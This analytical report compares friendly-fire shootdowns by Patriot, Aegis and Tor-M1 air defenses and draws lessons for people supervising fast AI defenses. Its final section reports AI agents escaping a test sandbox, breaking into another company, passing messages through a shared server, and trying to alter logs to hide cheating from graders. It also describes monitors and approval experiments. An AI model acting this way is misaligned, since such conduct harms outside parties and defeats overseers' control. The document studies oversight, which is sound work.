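Training changed too. Hawley thought the Army's most important change after 2003 was accepting that the system is not always right. Instructors added situations like those in Iraq and taught trainees how to query the computer to confirm or reject a classification. Such checking resembles the remedy that helped Skitka's students most, but Patriot's computer can return only Patriot's own data.

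The Army tested PDB-6 with soldiers between the summer of 2006 and early 2007, and Hawley saw simulated fratricides recur in that test. The unit had completed its training events without reaching the required standard. The test also produced conditions that lead to fratricide, such as lost network connections and tracks that the system dropped or matched incorrectly.

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), also reported problems for crews in its 2007 entry on Patriot, *Patriot / Medium Extended Air Defense System Combined Aggregate Program*. It stated that PDB-6 had increased some operators' workload and that some tasks demanded more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The office also found that Patriot's ability to work with other air defense systems had improved markedly since 2002.

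The test could not recreate the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, in which two batteries and their battalion had seemed to confirm each other's mistake. The Army had only one simulator of the kind it needed, so it could test only one battery at a time. It bought a second simulator for the next test.

According to Hawley, officials mostly ignored the problems with human performance when they asked for permission to release the software. Army testers classed soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the system's performance, so a weapon could pass its test even if its crews could not use it well.

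It's unclear what became of the Fire Coordination Center. Hawley described it in 2007 as a promising step, but DOT&E's entries on Patriot for 2012, 2013, 2017 and 2018 don't mention it.

### Four tests with the same training problem

DOT&E reported the same weakness in every later software build that it tested.

| Software | Test period | What DOT&E found about the crews |
|---|---|---|
| PDB-6 | 2006 to 2007 | Training inadequate for complex engagements; workload up for some operators |
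| PDB-6.5 | Planned for 2009 | Training inadequate for complex engagements |
| PDB-7 | May 2012 to January 2013 | Training inadequate for complex engagements; many experienced operators had left the unit |
| PDB-8 | October 2016 to November 2017 | Training inadequate for complex engagements; new problems in how people and equipment worked together |

Before the PDB-7 test, the Army moved many of the unit's experienced operators to units that were about to deploy. DOT&E called the transfers understandable, but they left the test unit with soldiers who varied widely in skill. The results may therefore make a deployed battalion look worse than it was, though they may fairly represent units that had just lost experienced people.

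These findings show that training remained poor, but not how likely Patriot still was to hit a friendly aircraft. DOT&E's public entries never define a "complex" engagement or count wrongful shots, and details of the system's effectiveness are classified. DOT&E did judge PDB-8 at least comparable to PDB-7 in effectiveness.

The tests also left out some of the conditions that had mattered in 2003. DOT&E first recommended in 2005 that the Army test Patriot in exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, and still listed this as undone in 2017. It also recommended a flight test against a target that imitated an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the Patriot crew had mistaken the Tornado for. The Army scheduled one for December 2007, but the recommendation was still open ten years later. DOT&E also asked the Army in 2006 to model IFF in the simulators. That request was still open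 in 2012 but was no longer listed by 2013.

Crews in flight tests could also predict too easily when a target would come. In August 2012 they overheard the range's communications as the targets launched. DOT&E asked for unannounced launches spread over longer periods, and repeated the request in 2017. The Aegis trials before the Vincennes shootdown had the same flaw.

PDB-8 did address two technical problems from the war. It included changes to reduce false tracks and improved Patriot's use of Mode 5, the encrypted successor to the Mode 4 queries that had performed poorly in Iraq. The Army finished testing PDB-8 in November 2017, more than 14 years after the shootdowns, and the results supported its decision to field the build. The public entries do not include how often Mode 5 works or how many false tracks remain. Better encryption would not have helped the Tornado if its transponder had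 no power, which the RAF board thought likely.

In 2017, Hawley judged that the Army had made real changes but had "a long way to go". Courses were not much longer, and most of the new material was added to the old curriculum. Operators still moved on before they became proficient. In tests of new software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced a situation they had never seen. He gave no rate for these incidents either, but DOT&E's four findings on training support his other criticisms.

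### The networked command system

The Army's most ambitious change is the Integrated Battle Command System (IBCS). It connects Patriot radars and launchers with Sentinel air-surveillance radars and with operations centers, where soldiers monitor the sky and direct engagements, according to DOT&E's *Army Integrated Air and Missile Defense (AIAMD)*. With IBCS, a crew can use data from other radars as well as the one beside it.

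This addresses a weakness seen in 2003, when Patriot radars of the same design seemed to confirm each other's false missile. A Sentinel is a different radar, so a false track on a Patriot screen is less likely to appear on a Sentinel's too. But if a network wrongly merges tracks from two objects, everyone connected to it may see the same mistake. The PDB-6 test had already shown the problems that badly matched tracks and lost connections could cause.

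IBCS finished its first full operational test in October 2022. DOT&E assessed whether soldiers could operate it and whether their training was adequate, but classified its findings. The office also told the Army to correct deficiencies it had found. A follow-on test began in June 2025 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, later than planned because the simulations of enemy threats were not good enough. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the Army could not fully fix the simulations and had to schedule a retest, and DOT&E expected testing to end in early 2026. The results were to inform the decision to give IBCS to the Army's operational Patriot battalions.

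Soldiers used the system successfully in a missile flight test on 2 October 2025, Pierce (2025) reported for the Army in *U.S. Army Conducts Missile Flight Test with Integrated Battle Command System*. Poland has fielded IBCS, and the United States plans to use it to defend Guam, according to the trade magazine Military Embedded Systems. The Army was already looking for a "smaller and more agile" version, Schere (2025) reported in *Army wants smaller, more agile design for IBCS architecture*.

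### How Aegis crews use automation

Hawley wanted Patriot units to become more like "high-reliability organizations", which do dangerous work in unpredictable conditions with few accidents. Two of his three examples, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers, come from the Navy. The Navy also runs an automated air defense much like the Army's. CSET set out the settings of the two systems side by side:

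| Who does what | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| A person labels each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer labels tracks | Separate rules for IFF queries, for identification and for removing false tracks | Automatic identification |
| The computer picks targets and a person fires | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic mode |
| The computer fires unless a person stops it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic mode |

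Patriot and Aegis can both fire by themselves, and they differ mainly in how crews decide when to let them. Paul Scharre, who worked on policy for autonomous weapons at the Pentagon until 2013, argued for the Navy's method in his 2018 book *Army of None*. Aegis crews write and rehearse rules in advance about which tracks the computer may act on and what it may do to them. The Navy calls these rules doctrine, and crews switch them on or off as the danger changes. A captain could, for instance, let the computer fire only at objects coming toward the ship at the speed and height of a sea-skimming missile, and leave every other decision to the crew.

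This lets people do much of the thinking when they are not under attack. The crew also knows what the computer will do, because they chose the rules. They would be less likely to lose track of the mode they were in, as Hawley believed the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown had done. The Army, by contrast, went into the PDB-7 test without a thorough exercise to work out its procedures, and DOT&E found that the procedures its crews used against some threats made Patriot perform worse.

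CSET adds that several qualified sailors help identify a track on an Aegis ship, and that they can do so manually even when the automatic functions are on. By contrast, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. CSET concludes that the Navy leaned toward human decisions and the Army toward automated ones.

The Vincennes shootdown is the obvious objection to using more people and less automation, and CSET raises it. CSET goes too far when it writes that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, because the crew was responsible for that judgment. But the case shows that this approach can produce a different error. Several sailors on the same voice circuit can repeat one colleague's mistake, much as neighboring Patriot radars may share a false track.

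The evidence that the Navy teaches skepticism is also weak. CSET relies on a training manual from 1991, three years after the airliner shootdown, so the manual cannot show what the crew of Vincennes had learned. According to the manual, IFF equipment may be faulty. But sailors must still assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the correct reply does not come, which is much the same logic the Patriot computer applied to the Tornado.

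Nobody has compared the two services under equal conditions. Patriot crews in 2003 operated while friendly aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, but nobody has published how many friendly flights Aegis ships have tracked in combat or how many false alarms their crews have rejected. Without those figures, the Navy may have had few accidents because fewer friendly aircraft flew near its ships. The comparison CSET published in November 2024 became less favorable to the Navy a month later, when the Aegis cruiser Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18.

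Rules written in advance also cover only the situations their writers foresaw. An unusual friendly aircraft can match a rule meant to identify enemies, as the Tornado did. Crews also need working equipment to supervise the rules. In March 2025, testers aboard the cruiser Chosin found problems with both Aegis and the network it uses to share tracks with other ships. DOT&E also reported continuing concerns about the reliability of the Aegis display system and its older radar.

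The Navy's method still seems better because it lets a crew automate only the clearest cases. But if Hawley is right about how little Patriot's automatic mode lets operators influence an engagement, the Army would have to change its software as well as its habits to adopt this method.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's general policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, including those an operator supervises and can stop.

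The directive's central rule is that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It sets no minimum time for a decision and no standard for the information a supervisor must have, so the appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation. A person need not approve every shot, so an automatic mode with a veto can comply.

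Other, more concrete requirements are that trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, and the Department of Defense text calls for "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Using the launchers' standby setting to prevent an automatic launch, as Patriot units did in 2003, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. The directive also aims to reduce "unintended engagements". Its definition, as quoted by the research group FAS, includes damage to people or objects that operators did not intend to target. Both jets shot down in 2003 would fit that definition.

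New autonomous weapons normally need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised systems that protect occupied bases or crewed ships and vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. Aegis in its automatic setting fits this exemption well. So does a Patriot battery guarding an air base, though one covering an advancing army, as near Karbala, fits it less well. The exemption makes sense because these defenses are often useless without automation. But it also means that weapons that have killed people by mistake can be developed and fielded without the most senior review, although the rules on design, testing and training still apply.

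The 2023 revision changed little of this. In the official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) stated that the core was the same. According to Breaking Defense, the text grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but no major new limits. The Pentagon has declined to say which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders cannot tell how strictly officials apply the rules.

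Hawley doubted that such language changes much. He wrote in 2017 that air defense systems had operated for roughly 20 years under a similar demand for "positive human control". In his account, nobody had clearly defined this demand, and it had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. He traced it to a law on strategic missile defense that required an "affirmative human decision" before a system could fire.

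The policy is now under revision again. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One stated aim, quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how he would protect American and allied forces if the new version shortened testing or limited operators' judgment. In July, with the update still pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse supervised systems with other kinds of autonomous weapon. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

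Patriot's history partly supports Gallego's concern about testing. Tests before 2003 revealed the classification errors, and later ones revealed the gaps in training, but the Army was slow to act on either. A shorter test would probably have missed more of these problems, since the incidents Hawley described tended to occur when events did not go as planned.

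## Aircraft shot down in error from 2020 to 2026

After the second Patriot shootdown in 2003, the Air Force made every battery ask for permission before firing. Iran's air defenses were under a similar order on 8 January 2020, when a missile operator near Tehran fired without permission and shot down an airliner.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, had just taken off from Tehran when Iranian forces fired missiles at it, killing all 176 people aboard. Several days later, Iran admitted that its forces had mistaken the aircraft for an American missile, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020). The United States had killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani five days before the shootdown, and Iran raised its air defense alert at about 4 a.m. on the day of the flight.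 From then on, every departing flight needed military clearance. Flight 752 received it at 6:10 a.m., World of Aviation reported.

The weapon was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made short-range missile system. Iran's Civil Aviation Organization found in July 2020 that soldiers had moved the battery and failed to realign it, so the directions on the operator's display were off by 107 degrees. The final report, which Iran published in March 2021 according to BEA's *Accident to the Boeing 737 registered UR-PSR operated by Air Ukraine International* (2021), gives 105. The earlier figure matches the headings that World of Aviation quotes. The airliner was flying on a heading of 309 degrees, roughly northwest:

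309° + 107° − 360° = 56°

The operator therefore saw a target that appeared to be flying from southwest to northeast. Iran's investigators thought he could still have recognized an airliner, according to the news site Rappler. That may be because an alignment error rotates the picture but does not change a target's displayed height or speed.

The operator tried to report the target to his coordination center, but recordings indicate that the center never received the message, according to the defense publisher Janes (2020). The center had cleared the flight four minutes earlier and might have spotted the alignment error. When he got no answer, the operator fired, violating a standing order to hold fire unless the center authorized it. He fired again thirty seconds later because the target had stayed on the same path, which was weak evidence of a threat because an airliner would have done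 the same.

The Iranian operator of the Tor-M1 chose to launch even though the rules required him to wait, so this kind of error can happen without an automatic firing mode. Like the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, he was cut off from headquarters and saw what wrongly appeared to be an attack. Unlike that crew, he did not have authority to fire in self-defense.

An order to ask before firing works only if the radio works and the operator treats silence as a refusal. A physical lock that only headquarters could release would have stopped this operator, but it would also have disabled the battery in a real attack if the radio failed.

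Iran's account puts most of the blame on the operator. *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*, by a Canadian government team, calls this explanation incomplete. Military experts told the team that the battery's immediate commanders would have been responsible for supervising him. The team noted in *Command and Control Failures* that a center coordinating civil and military traffic had radar and flight data on the airliner, but Iran has not shown whether anyone passed this to the battery. The misalignment would have skewed the measured direction of every target, so someone might have noticed it before Flight 752 took off.

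Iran's findings partly support the Canadian team. The July 2020 report listed the misalignment, the lost message, the wrong identification and the unauthorized launch, and concluded that the shootdown would not have happened if any one of them had been absent, according to Echo Live's *Iran blames misalignment and bad communication for shooting down Ukrainian jet*. The operator could not have fixed the communications failure himself, and Janes noted that the report did not explain it.

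### USS Gettysburg

The Gettysburg shootdown is a harder test of the earlier lessons because the crew used the Navy's method, which relies more on people. The cruiser was also the first of its class to undergo a deep modernization that included its air defenses, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18F Shot Down By Friendly Cruiser*.

Early on 22 December 2024 in the Red Sea (about 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time on the 21st), the crew fired an SM-2 missile at a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The two aviators saw the missile turn toward them and ejected before it hit. Within about a minute, the crew fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. The crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire, according to *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Air Force Times' account of the Navy's investigation. The crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis,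 the Yemeni movement that was attacking ships in the Red Sea.

Unlike the Patriot crews in Iraq, this crew had good reason to expect missiles. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times since October 2023, and they retaliated for that night's American strikes sooner than expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Friendly jets were therefore returning during an attack, the mixture of threats and friendly traffic that the Defense Science Board had expected after 2003.

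The crew was badly prepared to tell the two apart. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, although it was in charge of the group's air defense. Its officers had no part in planning the strikes, and people on watch did not understand when or by what route the jets would return, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025). Observers on the cruiser thought all the friendly aircraft had already landed.

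Several sources of information then failed at about the same time. The watch in the combat information center changed. A helicopter was landing on the cruiser, so the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar on an E-2D early-warning plane from the carrier malfunctioned. The cruiser's IFF also malfunctioned, and the F/A-18s appeared on the screens as "unknown".

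### The missing IFF reply

Watchstanders told investigators that the IFF system had often failed intermittently, for example by showing old replies or leaving out encrypted Mode 5 replies, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Link 16, the data network that jets and ships use to share their positions, had also been cutting out, and that evening it was down for about three hours. The new watch did not know about the IFF fault, according to The Washington Times (2025). Investigators blamed an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

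That belief changed what a missing reply seemed to mean. The weight of a missing reply as evidence of an enemy is:

weight = chance that an enemy shows no reply ÷ chance that a friendly aircraft shows no reply

Suppose that an enemy missile never replies and that a friendly jet's reply is missing 2 percent of the time when the equipment works. A missing reply then multiplies the odds that the target is an enemy by 50 (1 ÷ 0.02). If the equipment is not working half the time, a friendly jet's reply is missing 51 percent of the time, and the multiplier falls to about 2. A crew that thinks the equipment works will treat this very weak evidence as close to proof.

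This was an omission error, unlike those of the Patriot crews, who accepted their system's false identification of aircraft as missiles. Gettysburg's system showed unknown aircraft, which the crew mistook for missiles.

### The people who knew

According to The Washington Times, the report also cited "multiple data points" that should have marked the jets as friendly. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes the finding that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not provide "forceful backup". Forceful backup required people who doubted the engagement to keep saying so until someone with authority answered.

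In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described how this may have happened. At least one operator on Gettysburg had received a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The crew then lost track of the jet when they shut down part of the radar for the helicopter, and when they detected the jet again, someone labeled it an incoming missile. A second operator recognized the jet by its radar emissions but apparently reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the air defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for others to notice.

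Eyer wrote this months before the Navy released its investigation, and he relied on unnamed sources. The published findings generally fit his account but do not confirm each of these episodes. If he is right, the failure closely resembles the one on Vincennes, in that people on both ships noticed the error but did not change the captain's mind. On Vincennes, an officer called out "possible COMAIR" and nobody followed it up.

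### The captain's decision

The investigators concluded that the Gettysburg captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had "low situational awareness" and that his team was unable to help him regain it. Both he and Rogers depended on mistaken crews, but in 1988 Fogarty had found that Rogers acted prudently given what his crew told him.

Part of the difference is that the later investigators looked beyond the last few minutes. According to The War Zone, they concluded that the captain could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and watch teams beforehand. They also accepted that he did not control some of the earlier decisions that limited his choices. He had been surprised to learn that strike jets were being used for defense and called his superiors about it.

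The investigators also wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have made it harder for the watch to understand the situation, and Business Insider reported that they thought fatigue might have played a role. This explanation is about as tentative as the 1988 theory of scenario fulfillment, and the published excerpts do not describe how these factors might have affected the watch.

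The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blamed the shootdown on too little joint training, a lack of forceful backup and poor cohesion in the strike group. It did not mention the IFF. Navy officers told reporters that the software fault affected ships "across the board", so one crew's mistakes cannot account for it. They also said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis since the shootdown.

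Eyer says the Navy delivered software to Gettysburg without telling the crew that it had known faults, which delayed or blocked IFF, position and electronic warfare messages. If so, the Navy repeated the Army's failure to warn Patriot crews about classification errors found in tests. But the crew had seen the IFF fail many times, and investigators found that sailors had not properly reported the equipment failures up the chain of command. The oncoming watch could have learned of the fault from the people it relieved, even if the developers had not disclosed it.

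### The second missile

The strike group's admiral supervised Gettysburg through what the Navy calls command by negation. A subordinate commander acts on his own authority unless overruled by the admiral or by the battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the admiral. The cruiser's captain was in the loop, since the crew fired on his decision, while the admiral was on the loop, supervising the captain as a Patriot operator supervises a computer in automatic mode.

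The group's staff first saw a sign of trouble at 11:25 p.m., when its lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile. Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Almost five minutes passed before the battle watch captain gave an order to stop.

The investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet. But the two shots were only about a minute apart, which left the staff little time to realize that the first target was friendly, decide to intervene and get the order through to the cruiser. The criticism is much stronger for the minutes that followed, when the crew could still have fired at another aircraft. The War Zone reports that people on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, so even a prompt order might have failed.

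There is no clear evidence that anyone saved the second jet by aborting the missile. The Washington Times reported that the missile deactivated before impact but did not say why. The aviators remembered lighting their afterburners, watching the missile's motor burn out, and feeling the jet shake as the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them.

How long the captain had before the first shot is not public, but the finding that people across the group had enough time suggests that time was less of a constraint than in the Patriot shootdowns. No computer was counting down, and people hesitated over whether to interfere with a colleague's decision.

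### The F-15Es over Kuwait

At the start of March 2026, in the first days of the war between the United States and Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters within minutes. Nobody died. Both governments acknowledged friendly fire but gave no details while they investigated, according to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026).

Early reports differed about the weapon. New Lines Magazine reported that the Wall Street Journal had cited unnamed sources who blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter, while most observers assumed that a Kuwaiti Patriot battery had fired. Neither version was officially confirmed at the time. In December, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses". That phrase suggests a missile battery but could loosely include a fighter on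 patrol. The incident therefore should not count as another Patriot fratricide, or as evidence that such Patriot errors have stopped.

New Lines Magazine found it hard to see why a Patriot would confuse an F-15 with a ballistic missile, since the two look different on radar. That difference is not enough to rule Patriot out, because its computers made that kind of mistake in the 2003 shootdowns. But those shootdowns are not evidence that it happened again.

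Whichever weapon shot down the three jets, a shared cause is far more likely than three independent IFF failures. If each jet's reply failed to appear 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, all three would fail together only about eight times in a million (0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02). The jets might all have carried the wrong codes, the equipment querying them might have been faulty, or the shooter might have fired without checking. Despite its headline, the article offers no evidence that AI chose the targets.

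Toropin reported that a US Air Force F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026 after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, a term the Pentagon has adopted in place of "friendly fire". Slayton (2026) reports in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that the investigation is still open and that it is unclear whether anything hit the jet. The case is therefore a poor comparison for crews supervising a ship or a missile battery.

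### The cases side by side

In at least three of the five shootdowns with enough public detail to compare, no weapon would have fired unless a person acted. A default of holding fire may still have prevented other mistaken shootdowns, which would not appear in the table because it contains only failures.

| Case | Machine data | If nobody acted | IFF | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Right; the crew misread it | Hold | Airliner replied correctly; the crew also linked a stray military reply to it | About 78 seconds after it passed 20 miles |
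| Tornado, 2003 | Wrong; showed an anti-radiation missile | Unclear; the crew chose to fire | No reply; transponder had probably lost power | About a minute, or less than ten seconds |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Wrong; showed a ballistic missile | Fire, once a launcher was ready | No help; a real missile would not reply | None after a launcher became ready |
| Flight 752, 2020 | Wrong direction, by 105 or 107 degrees | Hold, by standing order | Not reported | At most a few minutes; 30 seconds between missiles |
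| Gettysburg, 2024 | Incomplete; showed "unknown" aircraft | Hold aboard the cruiser; the admiral had to intervene to stop a shot | Faulty on the cruiser | Not public; investigators judged it sufficient |
| Kuwait F-15Es, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

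## What the cases imply for people supervising fast AI defenses

The Patriot crews supervised a computer that could act before they had checked its work. People now similarly supervise AI that blocks cyberattacks, intercepts drones or contains another AI system that is misbehaving. These defenses can act within seconds, and a person may be able to stop them.

### Two AI defenses in use

Microsoft Defender, security software for company networks, has a feature called automatic attack disruption. Microsoft wrote in November 2025 that the feature isolates devices, disables compromised accounts and blocks malicious internet addresses "at machine speed", within set policies. According to Microsoft's documentation, customers can exempt particular devices, accounts and addresses beforehand, and their security staff can undo every automatic action afterward. Microsoft advises against exemptions because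 they can weaken the defense. A person supervising Defender is on the loop, but in practice can usually veto an action only after the software has taken it.

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after AI agents it was testing on hacking tasks escaped their closed environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a program in which an AI model carries out many steps by itself. Hugging Face said it detected and analyzed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own" (quoted in Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). OpenAI now has automated monitors examine its agents' written reasoning and actions, and page staff about the most serious alerts. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert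 is false.

The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the activity surfacing, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. The agents moved through Hugging Face's systems over three days, so a pause within an hour would have been soon enough in that case, but it would be too late for an attack that takes minutes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves". The company is working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

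### What a working veto needs

A veto protects people only if the supervisor can tell when the machine is wrong and stop it before it does harm. The shootdowns suggest that supervisors need time to act after an alert, evidence independent of the machine's, knowledge of what the machine will do if nobody responds, authority to overrule it, and practice with false alarms.

The time a supervisor has to act runs from when an alert arrives to the last moment when a stop would still work. For the F/A-18 in 2003, it fell to almost nothing once a launcher became ready. But more time does not guarantee a better decision. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity inside its research systems. Staff traced it to the hacking test and found that the agents were using a shared software server as a message board, but the on-call staff underrated this real alarm and advised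 that the test did not have to stop. The break-in at Hugging Face did not begin until two weeks later, so staff had plenty of time to stop the test.

Independent evidence has to come from a source unaffected by the machine's mistake. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, lists four components of effective oversight: knowledge of what a system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control and timely intervention. These overlap with the conditions here, but observing the system is not enough. The crew that shot down the Tornado could see their computer's conclusion but had almost nothing to compare it with.

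A supervisor also has to know what will happen if they do nothing. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown apparently thought that no missile would launch without a further order. The names of software settings can cause the same confusion. Patriot's semi-automatic mode needs a person's order to fire, but according to Microsoft's setup guide, the "Semi" setting in Defender lets attack disruption act without manual approval. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff are supposed to pause a test when they are unsure, whereas in June they let the test continue. Until the automatic shutdown is ready, the rule still depends on somebody answering the page.

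Formal authority to refuse to fire must also work in practice. Rogers could hold fire, but the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had to rely on Rogers to listen. A veto depends on people refusing to fire, as one Patriot crew reportedly did with the other F/A-18 in 2003, though that crew had more time than the one that fired.

Neither the Aegis crew in 1988 nor the Patriot crews in 2003 had practiced on false alarms. Crews learned little about recognizing an airliner from the Aegis sea trials, and Patriot's training simulator could not reproduce the false missile tracks.

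| Condition | Iran Air 655, 1988 | Tornado, 2003 | F/A-18, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time left after the alert | Short, but enough to read the altitude twice | Disputed: about a minute, or less than ten seconds | Almost none once a launcher became ready |
| Independent evidence | Available, but the senior officers did not use it | Missing | Weak; the batteries that agreed shared a design |
| Known default | Present: hold fire | Unclear | Missing: the director apparently did not expect a launch |
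| Authority to refuse | Present | Present | Present |
| Practice on false alarms | Missing | Missing | Missing from the simulator, though crews had seen false tracks |

The 1988 column needs a different reading from the others, because there the mistake was the crew's and the computer held the correction.

The only condition that all three cases met was that a person had the authority to refuse. A rule that only guarantees this authority would therefore not have changed any of them. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 goes further, but it does not guarantee the time or evidence a person needs to use a veto.

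### How far the comparison holds

The most important difference from air defense is that people can often undo a mistaken cyber defense. Security staff can reconnect a laptop or restore an account, but nobody could reverse the missile strike on the Tornado. Being able to undo an action gives a supervisor time that the Patriot crews did not have. Some harm can still be permanent. If the software cuts off a hospital's computers for an hour, reconnecting them does not recover the lost time.

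The harm from waiting also differs. The agents that broke into Hugging Face downloaded four private code repositories, and no later veto could undo that. Blocking first and checking afterward makes sense when a mistaken block is easy to reverse and a theft is not. A Patriot battery that fired first and checked afterward would kill people. Drone interception is closer to Patriot, since an interceptor destroys what it hits and the target might be a crewed aircraft.

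False alarms may also be far more common. American Patriot units wrongly fired about once for every 20,500 friendly sorties. Suppose a network defense wrongly acted at the same rate while judging a million events a day:

1,000,000 events ÷ 20,500 events per error ≈ 49 false alarms a day

Staff who handle 49 false alarms a day get plenty of practice, and their employer could measure how many they catch. The Army could not do this for its crews in 2003. But the staff may also start dismissing alerts, including real ones, without looking.

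The misleading signs in 1988 and 2003 arose by accident, from a stray transponder reply, a transponder that had probably lost power, and radar interference. An AI attacker could create such signs deliberately. It might make an important account look compromised so that the defense disables it, or set off false alarms until the staff stop checking them. Past false alarms would then be a poor guide to future ones, because the attacker could choose when to trigger them.

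The attacker might also target the supervisor's tools. OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders. None of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately saw, but the company still warns defenders to assume that models may attack "the control environment itself". The supervisor's stop button therefore needs to be as independent as the evidence, because a button that works through a compromised system may do nothing.

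A defending AI may also fail in a way its testers never saw. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers cannot list every possible failure through testing before release, because they build agents to choose their own steps across many situations. Practicing on known false alarms therefore gives supervisors limited protection against new kinds.

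The OpenAI incident only partly fits this argument. The agents unexpectedly invented a message board, but an internal team had noticed an agent using one in late May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp its significance. The Army had a similar problem before 2003, when testers knew about Patriot's classification errors but the crews did not. In both cases, the people in charge of stopping the system lacked information that others in the same organization already had.

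### How often people stop AI agents

Much of the recent evidence comes from coding agents, which write and run software for a user. The agent proposes a command and the user approves or refuses it, much as a Patriot operator does in semi-automatic mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of these requests. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because even a perfect supervisor would approve nearly all the commands if nearly all of them were safe.

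Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They also gave the same commands to an automated check. The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6 percent), and the check blocked 937 (89 percent). The published figures allow a fuller breakdown:

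| | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The right-hand column matters most to someone supervising a fast defense because it shows the machine's mistakes. The testers caught 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5 percent. At their usual rate, they would have caught about 16. The commands the machine wrongly passed evidently tended to look safe to people too, probably because both were checking the same text. Adding a person to the automated check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

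The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Its article does not report how many safe commands the check blocked by mistake, so the experiment measures only one of the two errors a defense can make. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agreed that people tire of approving every step, but noted that the check still missed 11 percent and asked for more independent confirmation.

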